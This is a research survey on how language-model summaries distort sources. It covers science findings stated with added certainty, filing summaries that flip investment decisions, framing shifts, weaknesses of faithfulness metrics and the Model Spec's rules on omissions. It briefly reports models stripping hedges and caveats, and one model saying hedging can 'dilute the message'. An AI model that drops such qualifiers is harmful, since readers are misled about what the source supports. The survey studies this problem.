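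Using the past tense helps less than the 2025 recommendations imply. Laypeople rated past-tense conclusions only somewhat below generic ones, and Peters and colleagues now doubt that the past tense reliably stops readers from overgeneralizing. This also weakens the earlier study's main measure, because changing "was" to "is" may only slightly change what a lay reader concludes. Stating which patients were studied and how long the trial lasted would tell that reader more.

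The participants also chose the best wording for a hypothetical treatment result. Among the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of its 50 chats, explaining in one that hedging can "dilute the message." DeepSeek chose it only twice. These judgments all concerned isolated sentences, so readers might reach different conclusions from a full article or a longer summary.

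### Possible causes

In comments published by Healthcare in Europe, Chin-Yee pointed to the training data. Overgeneralization is common in science writing, so models trained on it would reproduce the pattern. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the media report around 30% of scientific findings with added certainty. They also saw signs of imitation in their news task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model adopted phrases typical of science journalism, such as "Scientists have," and stronger verbs like "discovered." The smallest GPT-5.4 model usually kept the source's "We find" and distorted certainty less. But the models changed certainty more often than the human reporters did, and they also changed it in plain paraphrases, so copying journalists' habits can't be the whole explanation.

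Training on human texts may soon add to the problem. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" appeared 22.8% less often in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. The timing is consistent with researchers' AI tools removing hedges, but does not prove that they do. If they do, future models will learn from abstracts that AI tools have already made less cautious.

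Peters and Chin-Yee also blame the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly. Raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a precise and hedged one. They note as support that GPT-4.5, then available only as a preview, generalized less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one model and we can't tell from the word "preview" how OpenAI trained it. Belem and colleagues cite a more direct experiment, which found that models began to favor words expressing certainty after training on human preferences, and that the preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty. That experiment used question answering, so it does not show that this training makes models strengthen claims when they summarize.

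Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims because they already accept them as true. They asked the models about each finding separately and found no meaningful connection between their answers and how they changed the wording. Differences in length did not fully explain the changes either.

Peters and colleagues suggest that models write generic statements because they rate such statements as especially credible. ChatGPT-5 fits this account, but DeepSeek does not. Both rated generic statements as more credible than laypeople did, yet DeepSeek almost never chose one as the best wording. An earlier DeepSeek model was among the three worst in the summary test, so the wording a model recommends in a survey may be a poor predictor of what it writes in a summary.

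## Company filings: when a summary changes the decision

Changing "was" to "is" may hardly affect a reader's conclusion, but leaving out one caveat can reverse it. A more direct test of a summary is whether someone makes the same decision from it as from the source. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on company reports in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, with language models standing in for investors.

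They collected texts from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The texts were 300 management-discussion sections, in which executives explain the quarter's results in a regulatory filing, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present the results to analysts. A model then compressed each text into exactly 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. The simplest prompt asked for the 20 "most material facts," one per bullet.

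A *decision model* read either the full text or the bullets and estimated what the information implied for the company's shares over the next quarter. It assigned probabilities to three outcomes: bearish (a return below −5%), neutral, and bullish (a return above 5%). It was told not to use share prices or any outside knowledge of the company. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each served separately as the decision model, and three readings of every text were averaged.

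### Measuring a changed decision

The decision is the outcome with the highest probability. The *decision flip rate* is the share of documents for which the summary leads to a different decision than the source.

The *total variation distance* measures how far the probabilities moved, whether or not the decision changed. With *p*ₛ for the belief after reading the source, *p*꜀ for the belief after reading the compressed text, and *v* for each of the three outcomes, it is

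*d*(*p*꜀, *p*ₛ) = ½ Σ |*p*꜀(*v*) − *p*ₛ(*v*)|

The distance is 0 if the two beliefs are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Here is an invented example:

| | Bearish | Neutral | Bullish |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the source | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After the summary | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The decision changes from bullish to bearish, so this document counts as a flip. The distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.25, which means a quarter of the probability has moved.

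The two measures can give conflicting results. If the belief goes from (0.10, 0.46, 0.44) to (0.10, 0.44, 0.46), the decision flips although the distance is only 0.02. A change from (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) to (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) leaves the decision bullish, but the distance is 0.40. An investor who buys more shares when more confident would care much more about the second change.

### The noise floor

A language model can give different answers to the same text, so some decisions would change even without compression. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had the decision models read the full source again. The decision changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the earnings calls. These rates are the *noise floor*, the rate of change expected even with a perfect summary.

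When GPT-5.4 mini wrote the summaries from the simple prompt, the decision changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. The average distance on filings tripled, from 0.050 to 0.153.

The 7.0% is an average across two models, and the reported spread implies a floor of about 3% for one and 11% for the other. But both models changed their decisions on about 30% or more of the filings when they read the summaries, so noise explains only a small part of the result.

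Three other models' summaries also produced flip rates more than twice the floor, though often on different documents. Two models' summaries of the same text led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. Some models' summaries tended to make decisions more bearish, and others more bullish. Whether a summary preserves a filing's message therefore depends partly on which model writes it.

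Longer summaries helped less than one might expect. The researchers varied the length from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 of the documents, and the flip rate stayed well above the floor even at 40. Two programs that delete the least informative words and keep the rest verbatim had the worst results, with flip rates between 41% and 60%. At 4% of the original length, their output is hardly readable.

### Headlines without their context

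To see what the summaries had lost, the researchers had a model split each source into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and give every fact one of three labels:

- *Headline*: a main signal for investors, such as "Revenue rose 12%."
- *Context*: something that changes how a headline should be read, such as "Most of the growth came from a single order that will not repeat."
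- *Boilerplate*: background or procedure, such as "The company reports its results in U.S. dollars."

(The examples are invented.) The model had to classify a fact as context if removing it would change how the decision model interpreted a headline, or if the fact combined a result with its qualifier.

Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The prompt probably made this worse because it required exactly one fact per bullet, so the model could include the remark about the single order only by leaving out another result. A human analyst would have written "revenue rose 12%, mostly from a one-time order."

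Summaries of the earnings calls kept most of their context, apparently because the transcripts were shorter, but they still reversed almost a quarter of the decisions. Lost context therefore can't fully explain the reversals, and the choice of headlines must matter too.

### The add-back test

A fall in the share of context facts does not prove that the missing facts caused the flips, so the researchers ran an *add-back test*. They took the summaries that had flipped a decision, appended context facts that the summaries had left out, and gave the results to the decision model. On filings, the model returned to the decision it had made from the source in 37% of cases.

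Some of those decisions would have reverted anyway, because a belief close to the boundary between two outcomes can change back on any new reading. The researchers therefore ran two placebo conditions, appending the same number of facts that were either boilerplate or picked at random from the same filing. These placebos reversed 16% to 19% of the flips. The gap of about 20 percentage points between the context and the placebos is the best estimate of the context's own effect. The gap was narrower on earnings calls, where context reversed 33% of the flips and the placebos reversed 19% to 27%.

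Most flipped decisions stayed flipped even after the missing context was restored. The longer summaries also exceeded the 20-bullet limit, so the test helps diagnose the problem but doesn't provide a fix. It also included only summaries that had flipped the decision. Adding context to the others might have changed some decisions that were already right, so more context may not always be safer.

### Asking for qualifiers

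The obvious remedy is to ask for the context, so a second prompt instructed the model to keep the comparison that gives a number its meaning and any caveats that change the interpretation. This goes further than stand-alone rewriting, which clarifies what a sentence refers to but not how much weight it deserves. The summaries stayed at about 4% of the source's length.

| | Filings | Earnings calls |
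|---|---|---|
| Full source, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Simple prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Simple summaries by two models, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Prompt asking for qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audited choice between two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

*Share of documents with a changed decision, averaged over the two decision models.*

The new prompt removed about a third of the flips on filings without making the summaries longer. The improvement on earnings calls was small enough to be due to chance.

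However, besides asking for qualifiers, the prompt told the summarizing model that another model would use the bullets to make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgment, and that the goal was to preserve the source's direction and confidence. Some of the gain may come from describing the test in the prompt. People who ask a chatbot to summarize a report rarely say what decision they will use the summary for, and may not know yet.

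The last row of the table adds an audit. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each wrote a summary with the longer prompt, and an AI agent looked for points where the summaries differed. The agent searched the source for the relevant terms, read short passages around them, and picked the summary that overclaimed less. It had to use that summary unchanged, because in early trials agents that could edit a summary tended to damage the context the summary had preserved.

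In one case, the source was an earnings call by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Executives described Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defense system, as an opportunity they could not yet put a number on, and warned that older programs might still cause losses. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The other kept both qualifications, and the agent chose it. With Gemini as the decision model, the first summary led to a bullish decision, while the source and the second summary both led to a neutral one.

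The audit's overall contribution is uncertain. The drop from 21.2% to 19.5% on filings could easily be due to chance, as could the change on earnings calls. On calls, the agent beat a random choice between the same two summaries by 3.7 percentage points, but the method cost almost twice as much as a single summary with the longer prompt. The prompt is therefore the better starting point for a developer with a limited budget. Even the best method flipped decisions on filings almost three times as often as rereading did.

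### Is the full source the right reference?

The flip rate treats the decision model's reading of the full text as correct, but that reading may be wrong. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI systems for financial research, found that a disclosure had almost no influence on a model's decision when the model read a long filing directly. If the decision model overlooks an important warning on page 30 and a summary puts it in the third bullet, the decision may flip because the summary is better, and the flip rate would count that as a failure.

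Lee and colleagues found further evidence for this when they tried their audited summaries in a commercial system that predicts share returns. The correlation between the system's ranking of companies and their later returns was 8.3% higher with the audited summaries than with the original texts. If the improvement was not luck, the full text did not lead to the best available decision. Luck is a real possibility, because the paper gives only relative changes and covers three quarters.

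The decision model also differs from an investor, who would know the share price, remember the last quarter and might phone the company. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test human analysts.

I think the test's most serious limitation is that it covers only one decision. Suppose a filing says the company will save money by moving production and will close its Ohio plant in June. A summary that mentions only the savings may leave a shareholder's decision unchanged, but it omits what an employee about to buy a house near the plant needs to know. Errors can also cancel out. A summary that omits both a record order and a large lawsuit may still lead to "neutral," but for the wrong reasons.

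Asking for a finer answer to the same question can change which method looks best. When the researchers divided returns into five bands instead of three, the prompt asking for qualifiers did no better than the simple prompt on earnings calls, with 30.7% of decisions changed with each. On filings, the prompt asking for qualifiers did slightly better than the audit.

Still, the flip rate catches problems that checks of individual statements miss, because a summary can change the decision even when every bullet in it is true. It suits a system built for one known decision much better than a general summarizer. Measuring it also requires making the decision from the full source, so a developer who does this for every summary loses much of what compression was meant to save.

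### Framing and human readers

Summaries can change people's decisions too. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that models' summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews and news interviews in 26.42% of cases, for example from positive to neutral. They also had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for readers of the reviews. Both the paper and the university describe this as "32% more likely," but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%.

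The researchers chose reviews whose sentiment the summary had changed drastically, for example from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, reports that only 1.4% to 2.2% of product review summaries changed from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a badly distorted summary can influence readers, but doesn't measure the effect of an average one. The models were also small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

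Like the flip rate, the sentiment figure depends on reading the source correctly. The earlier version includes a tablet review that opens with praise, lists several faults, and ends with the writer "disappointed" and sending the tablet back. Software labeled the review neutral and its summary negative, so the summary counted as a distortion. But the reviewer returned the tablet, so the negative summary was arguably accurate.

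In news, the shift often comes from word choice. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. One article reported a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The human summary roughly stated that finding, while a model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal." Human summaries gave this kind of slant to political news about 53% of the time and to health and science news 31% of the time, and many of the larger models exceeded both figures. But the paper compares model summaries with human summaries, not with the articles, so a model that repeated a slant already in the article would count as adding one.

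### Disagreement that disappears

Some sources, such as a set of film reviews or the responses to a public consultation, have many authors who disagree. A summary can mislead by making them sound unanimous.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarized 1,000 Americans' opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. A model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. The opinions of people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When software picked out unusual opinions instead, the gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, it was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the effect is real, though small. Some gap is reasonable, since a short summary can't give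 a rare opinion as much room as a common one, but the summary should still mention it.

Results vary much more between models when the task is to report a disagreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) used film reviews and found that critics openly contradicted each other about some aspect of roughly 40% of the films. A judge model rated how clearly each summary showed such conflicts, on a scale from 1 to 10. With the same method, one small Llama model scored 1.18 and a small Qwen model scored 6.68, though part of that gap came from broken summaries.

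The researchers then had one model record what each critic thought of the plot, the acting and so on, and used an algorithm to combine these opinions into the overall position that conflicted least with them. The summarizing model only had to put that position into words. The small Llama model's score rose to 6.42, and all four open models scored between 6.42 and 6.79. Settling the overall position before writing the summary made the score depend much less on which model wrote it.

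### Summaries of summaries

An AI system that follows a company over time may summarize a filing, merge that summary with others, and summarize the result. Each step can use only what the previous step kept.

Small models can badly distort a text by translating it repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had them translate news articles and other texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story had become one about a bus fined $50,000 over a large rock. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation following a collision and an explosion. In chains that combined several languages and models, the original supported only 5% to 8% of the claims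 in the output after ten rounds. Translating through French, German or Dutch distorted the texts far less than translating through Thai, and stricter prompts and less random settings also helped.

Larger models can accumulate errors too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The documents included computer code and music notation, so the figure does not apply directly to summaries of prose.

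Repeated paraphrasing does not always make the distortion worse. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase scientific findings five times, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first round. Certainty kept rising only in the radiology reports, where decreases stayed flat, so the errors did not cancel out. Those reports contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words, which may be why they still had hedges to lose in later rounds.

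In finance, an intermediate summary can affect a decision more than the document itself. *Reading Is Not Using* also tested a system that kept a running summary as it worked. Removing a disclosure from that summary alone reduced the disclosure's influence on the decision by 65%, even though the model had processed the document containing it.

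## What faithfulness tests measure and what they miss

Scoring a summary's faithfulness takes less work than measuring its flip rate, because nobody has to make a decision from the full source. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that many benchmarks measure only faithfulness. Faithfulness scores can reveal invented facts, but a summary can leave out a decisive caveat without lowering its score.

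### From shared words to atomic facts

The oldest automatic measures, such as ROUGE (2004), count the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Two summaries can share nearly all their words but differ in one that changes the meaning. Min and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with people's judgments of faithfulness on five kinds of English text. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.38, and none was statistically significant.

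Later methods compare the summary with the source itself. Entailment models estimate whether the source logically implies each sentence of the summary. Question-answering methods generate questions, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and check whether the answers match. In the same study, two entailment models had correlations of 0.28 to 0.75, depending on the kind of text, and a question-answering method had correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. The correlations for a judge model based on GPT-4o were mostly between 0.5 and 0.75.

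A sentence can contain one true claim and one false one, so some methods first split the text into atomic facts. FActScore (2023) did this for biographies and checked each fact against outside evidence. For a summary, the evidence is the source:

atomic-fact score = facts that the source supports ÷ all facts in the summary

A language model can do both the splitting and the checking. Using a different model from the one that wrote the summary is safer, because Min and colleagues found that models were systematically biased when grading their own summaries.

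### A misleading summary with a perfect score

In the letter, the inspector says that the old bridge is safe for cars at up to 30 km/h and that rust on two of its nine cables is normal. He and four colleagues disagree with the council's engineer, who thinks the bridge should close. The table shows scores for three invented summaries of the letter.

| Summary | Facts the letter supports | Key facts included |
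|---|---|---|
| *Alarming:* Two of the old bridge's nine cables show rust. The council's engineer thinks the bridge should close. | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| *Fair:* The inspector says the old bridge is safe for cars at up to 30 km/h. He disagrees with the council's engineer, who thinks it should close. | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| *Fair, with a slip:* The same text, plus "Five colleagues agree with him." | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

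The alarming summary contains three atomic facts: the bridge has nine cables, two of them show rust, and the engineer thinks the bridge should close. The letter supports all three, so the summary scores 100%, although most readers will assume the inspector was warning the council. The summary with the wrong number of colleagues scores 75%, but its readers would understand the dispute correctly.

The last column shows a second score, completeness, which some benchmarks report beside faithfulness:

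completeness = key facts that the summary includes ÷ all key facts in the source

The seven key facts here are the condition for safety, the number of cables, the rust, that the rust is normal, the engineer's view, the inspector's disagreement and the colleagues' agreement. The alarming and the fair summary each include three, so completeness doesn't distinguish them either. Dropping the number of cables from the list as trivial would put the fair summary ahead by 50% to 33%. Because every key fact counts equally, the ranking depends on how the source is divided into facts.

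A low completeness score wouldn't be much reason to suspect a summary, because good summaries also score low. In the tests by Min and colleagues, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86% to 89% for faithfulness on English texts but only 50% to 55% for completeness. The two scores can also rank models differently. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, was slightly more faithful than Gemini 1.5 Pro (87.0% against 86.2%) but included only 37% of the key facts, while Gemini included 55%.

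The way benchmarks write key facts makes caveats easy to lose. The model that listed the facts was instructed to put one idea in each sentence and avoid linking words such as "but" and "because." A result and the caveat that limits it therefore become two separate facts, and a summary gets the same credit for including either one. The lists of what to look for in news and interviews include counterarguments, but the list for medical papers has no category for a study's limitations.

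### Why graders ignore omissions

The alarming summary's perfect score is partly by design. Min and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge whether each summary sentence was faithful, and gave them advice from three copies of a language model. One copy had to argue that the sentence was faithful, another had to argue that it wasn't, and the third weighed their arguments and proposed a label, which the workers saw before deciding. The third copy's prompt includes, twice in a row, the rule that a sentence is "factually consistent even if it omits specific details."

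The rule is reasonable because every summary sentence leaves something out, so the copy assigned to attack the summary could object to all of them. Faithfulness scores would then fall as summaries got shorter, whether or not they contained errors. The benchmark also measures omissions separately, through its completeness score.

A missing caveat is relevant to both faithfulness and completeness, but neither score handles it well. Graders are told to overlook it when scoring faithfulness, and the completeness score counts it as one missing fact among many. The add-back test on company filings avoids this by checking how the missing facts affect the reader's conclusion.

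The rules are also unclear about conditions. A grader could accept "The old bridge is safe for cars" by treating the missing speed limit as an omitted detail, or reject it because the sentence must also keep the original meaning. Other rules allow broader terms and "appropriate generalizations" if the source supports them. Peters and Chin-Yee counted many generalizations in science summaries as errors, so the same sentence could pass one test and fail the other.

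### A measure that penalizes omissions

Adeola (2026) trained a model that measures how similar two texts are, and the results in *Focus On Facts* suggest why rewarding summaries for keeping everything would not solve this problem.

Ordinary similarity measures are too sensitive to wording. Adeola took more than 83,000 short texts and had a language model write two versions of each. One expressed the same facts differently, usually at much greater length. The other was a near-copy with one error, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium." On the texts set aside for testing, the similarity model rated the version with the error as closer to the original 99.58% of the time before training and about 71% of the time after.

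The training also made the measure worse at judging summaries. Adeola tested it on 1,600 summaries of news articles that experts had rated for consistency with the source. The correlation between the similarity scores and the experts' ratings fell from an already weak 0.21 to 0.02.

Adeola explains the drop with sets. If *F*(*T*) is the set of facts in a text *T*, the training rewarded pairs of texts for which

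*F*(*T*₁) = *F*(*T*₂),

but a faithful summary only has to satisfy

*F*(summary) ⊆ *F*(source).

A good summary of a news article contains a small part of the article's facts, so the trained model tends to treat it as a bad copy. This is probably not the whole explanation, because training also pushed most pairs of texts toward high similarity scores, which makes them harder to rank. Faithfulness tests ignore facts the summary leaves out, while a test of full retention penalizes every omission. A test for misleading omissions would have to pick out the few that change how readers understand the facts the summary keeps.

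### Sentences on which careful readers disagree

Researchers usually judge an automatic score by how well it matches human labels, so errors in those labels carry over to the score. People agree less about faithfulness than about whether a summary contains a given fact. In the study by Min and colleagues, agreement among three workers was 0.58 for faithfulness and 0.79 for key facts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The workers all saw the same advice from the models, which probably raised both figures.

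Some of the disagreement comes from vague instructions. Ding and colleagues, who discussed the golfer's green jacket, replaced the usual choice between "faithful" and "unfaithful" with a decision tree. For each summary sentence, an annotator asks:

1. Does the sentence state a fact? If not, it needs no check.
2. Does the document alone imply it? If so, it is supported, either explicitly or implicitly.
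3. Does the document contradict it? If so, it is unfaithful.
4. Does the document imply it when combined with reliable outside knowledge? If so, it belongs in the gray zone with the green jacket. If not, it is fabricated.

When a sentence has two readings that lead to different labels, the annotators keep both and mark the sentence as ambiguous. In one case, a summary reported that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007." The protests did happen in 2007, but the article does not date the move. The sentence is accurate if "in 2007" refers to the protests and unsupported if it refers to the relocation.

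Two graduate students labeled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries this way. They had to cite a web page for every gray-zone label and give evidence from the document for every unfaithful one. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful. Across all the models, about 9% of sentences were in the gray zone. If GPT-5's share was close to this average, counting gray-zone sentences as errors would raise its error rate from about 6% to about 15%. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but their scores can be meaningfully compared with older ones only if both benchmarks treat gray-zone sentences the same way.

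An annotator following the tree would reject "The old bridge is safe for cars" because the letter sets a speed limit. However, no question in the tree covers what a summary leaves out.

### One bad sentence among many

Most faithfulness benchmarks contain only one human label for each summary. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If each sentence is labeled 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful, the summary's label should therefore be the lowest sentence label. *Averaging Bias* tests whether people follow this rule or accept a summary when most of it is right. A summary with sentence labels 1, 1 and 0 should be labeled 0, but the average is 0.67, and an annotator with a good overall impression may well approve it.

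The researchers had five open models label every sentence in the summaries from four benchmarks. They then checked whether the human labels correlated better with the lowest sentence label or with the average.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the average fit better | Approved summaries that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences that a person confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
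| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

*Figures from Averaging Bias. "Approved" means that the human label was "faithful." The last column comes from up to 25 flagged summaries per benchmark.*

Averaging a judge's labels matched the human labels better than using only the lowest one for all five judges on two of the benchmarks, but the evidence from the other two is mixed. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the most accurate judge's labels had a correlation of 0.47 with the human labels when averaged and 0.39 when only the lowest was used.

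Weak judges could produce this pattern even if the annotators made no mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence out of eight, the lowest label drops from 1 to 0 while the average hardly moves. As a check, a person labeled 492 sentences without seeing the judges' answers. The best judge disagreed with this person on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst on up to 29%. The researchers calculated the error rate needed to explain the result, and all five judges' disagreement rates were below it.

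The manual review provides more direct evidence. Of the 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in approved summaries, the reviewer confirmed 61 as unfaithful. Some of these contained only stray text from a website's menus, especially in HaluEval, but others overstated the source or attributed something to the wrong person. The researchers also found that people had accepted some individual sentences that contained an unsupported claim.

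The main result concerns the label for the whole summary, although the title describes human annotations as "not locally faithful." People may judge each sentence well when asked, yet forgive one bad sentence when they rate an eight-sentence summary as a whole. Benchmark designers could therefore improve their labels by collecting one for each sentence. Until they do, an automatic metric that misses isolated errors may match human ratings better than a strict one.

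### Checking citations in scholarly papers

Academic papers briefly restate other papers, and many of these restatements are wrong. Researchers call a citation that misstates its source a "quotation error," even if it contains no quotation marks. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two audits by other researchers. One found that 81.2% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals were accurate. The other found errors in 25% of 250 citations in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

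They tested whether models could find such errors, using F1, a score that combines two percentages. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's warnings that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of the real errors that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

A model that finds three errors in ten, and is right in three out of ten warnings, has an F1 of 30%.

The easier of the two tests used 1,182 scientific claims, each making a single point and paired with the abstract of the cited paper. The models had to decide whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or did not contain enough information. The best one, a small Qwen model the team had trained for the task, had an average F1 of 87.4% across the three answers. The harder test used 222 real citations from the audit of leading journals. On this test the best average was 53.2%, and no system scored above 30% at finding the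 errors.

Real citations are harder because one sentence may make several points and the evidence may be anywhere in the cited paper. The set also counts minor inaccuracies as errors, along with claims that the source contradicts. Qwen-Plus had a lower average F1 with the full paper (35.1%) than with the abstract and ten selected sentences (38.1%).

The mistakes on single claims show that a model can wrongly accept a claim because the source covers the same topic. Before training, the small Qwen model answered "supported" for 87% of the claims. It accepted a claim that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before six months of age, although the abstract mentioned neither number. Even after training, a model accepted the claim that Nigerian doctors were the largest group of doctors in the United States who had trained in sub-Saharan Africa. The abstract reported only that their number had grown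 the most.

The error scores on real citations are imprecise because the set probably contains only a few dozen errors. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier and did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini. Stronger models would probably do better, but the drop from 87% to about 50% is a reason to test a judge on the kind of sentence it will check. The judge in the clinical study agreed with people on about nine claims in ten, but it only had to compare each claim with short quotations.

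### People as checkers

If neither scores nor judge models are reliable enough, a developer might leave the check to someone who knows the source. People caught the errors in several of the press cases, but they had a text or recording to compare with the article. According to *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026), a person who relies on memory is less able to catch such errors.

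The researchers first had two consumer AI systems summarize two nearly identical animated clips in which a red car hits a pedestrian at a junction. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that each clip lasts 25 seconds and that the collision is its only notable event. The systems wrote 20 summaries, and 19 did not mention that the car hit anyone.

This rate may not apply to other sources, because the researchers used only two clips and summarizing video is a different task from shortening a text. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), models summarized 120 clips, and reviewers judged 64.2% of the summaries complete and 55% factually accurate. Only 37.5% were both. About one in six of all the summaries must therefore have been accurate but incomplete, and would have passed a faithfulness test despite leaving out something legally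 relevant.

In the second part of the study, 328 people watched a video of the accident, later read either an accurate or a misleading summary of it, and then took a memory test about the video. Accuracy was 84% after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Khusainov (2026) reports on the Russian site Medical Insider that the effect appeared whether people believed a person or an AI system had written the summary.

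The experiment used deliberately misleading summaries, so the gap of 39 percentage points shows how a wrong detail can affect a reader's memory but does not measure the harm from a typical AI summary. The AI systems usually left out the collision, whereas the participants read a summary with a wrong detail. A viewer may notice that the collision is missing.

The result still matters for any system that relies on human review. SmarterArticles notes that police officers in several American states file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. Reading the draft may change what an officer remembers of the scene, which would make the officer less able to correct it. Sim and colleagues warn that AI mistakes may distort the memories of the people who are supposed to correct those mistakes. An officer can reduce this risk by writing their own account before reading the draft, and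 by checking the draft against the recording.

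## Writing context preservation as a requirement and testing it

A police officer checking a drafted report against the recording has to decide which omissions count as errors. A developer who wants a model to shorten texts without misleading anyone has to make the same decision for thousands of summaries, so they need a written rule and a way to test whether the summaries follow it.

### What OpenAI's published rules cover

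AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioral principles, while OpenAI maintains a detailed specification.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) covers misleading omissions in its rule against lying. The assistant should not mislead people by making false statements or by intentionally withholding facts that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth." Another rule forbids the assistant to steer users toward its own agenda, for instance through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints." On topics with several sides, the assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

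The rule against lying resembles the Supreme Court's test of a material change in meaning, but it covers only deliberate omissions. If a model drops the bridge's speed limit because the user wanted one short sentence, a tester can hardly tell whether the omission was deliberate, and it makes no difference to the driver. So a rule for testing summaries has to apply to the text, regardless of intent.

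The same rule protects the user's understanding of "the truth," which may differ from what the source says. The rule doesn't specify whether the model should follow or correct a mistaken article, or how to decide when a change is material.

Under OpenAI's separate rule for tasks that "transform" a text, such as translating or reformatting it, the assistant should change only what the user asked it to change. This rule is hard to apply to a summary, because the user has asked for changes without saying which ones. The assistant may point out a problem with the text in a chat, but it should do the task without comment when other software will use the output. In OpenAI's example, the assistant adds type labels to faulty code and mentions the fault only when it is replying in a chat. A summary that goes straight into another program would likewise arrive without a warning, so any caveat that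 matters has to be in the summary itself.

None of these passages defines what readers can assume about text in quotation marks. One instructs the assistant to avoid subjective terms "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources," an exception that is only useful if readers can tell a direct quotation from a paraphrase.

The guidance on uncertainty has the most useful wording for a test. Its rule of thumb is that the assistant should "communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior." That passage is about the model's own uncertainty, but applying the same idea to a source's caveats would give "materially" a practical meaning, because a caveat would be material if including it would (or should) influence the user's behavior.

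OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new principles for teenage users, guidance on false premises and a section on the assistant's capabilities and limits. They mention no change to the rules on omission, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI calls the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior." The Spec is a target, since OpenAI also writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. *SpecEval* automatically audits models against their developers' published rules and reports compliance gaps of up to 20%. Such an audit needs rules that two testers would apply the same way, and "materially" is too vague for that.

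### A proposed requirement

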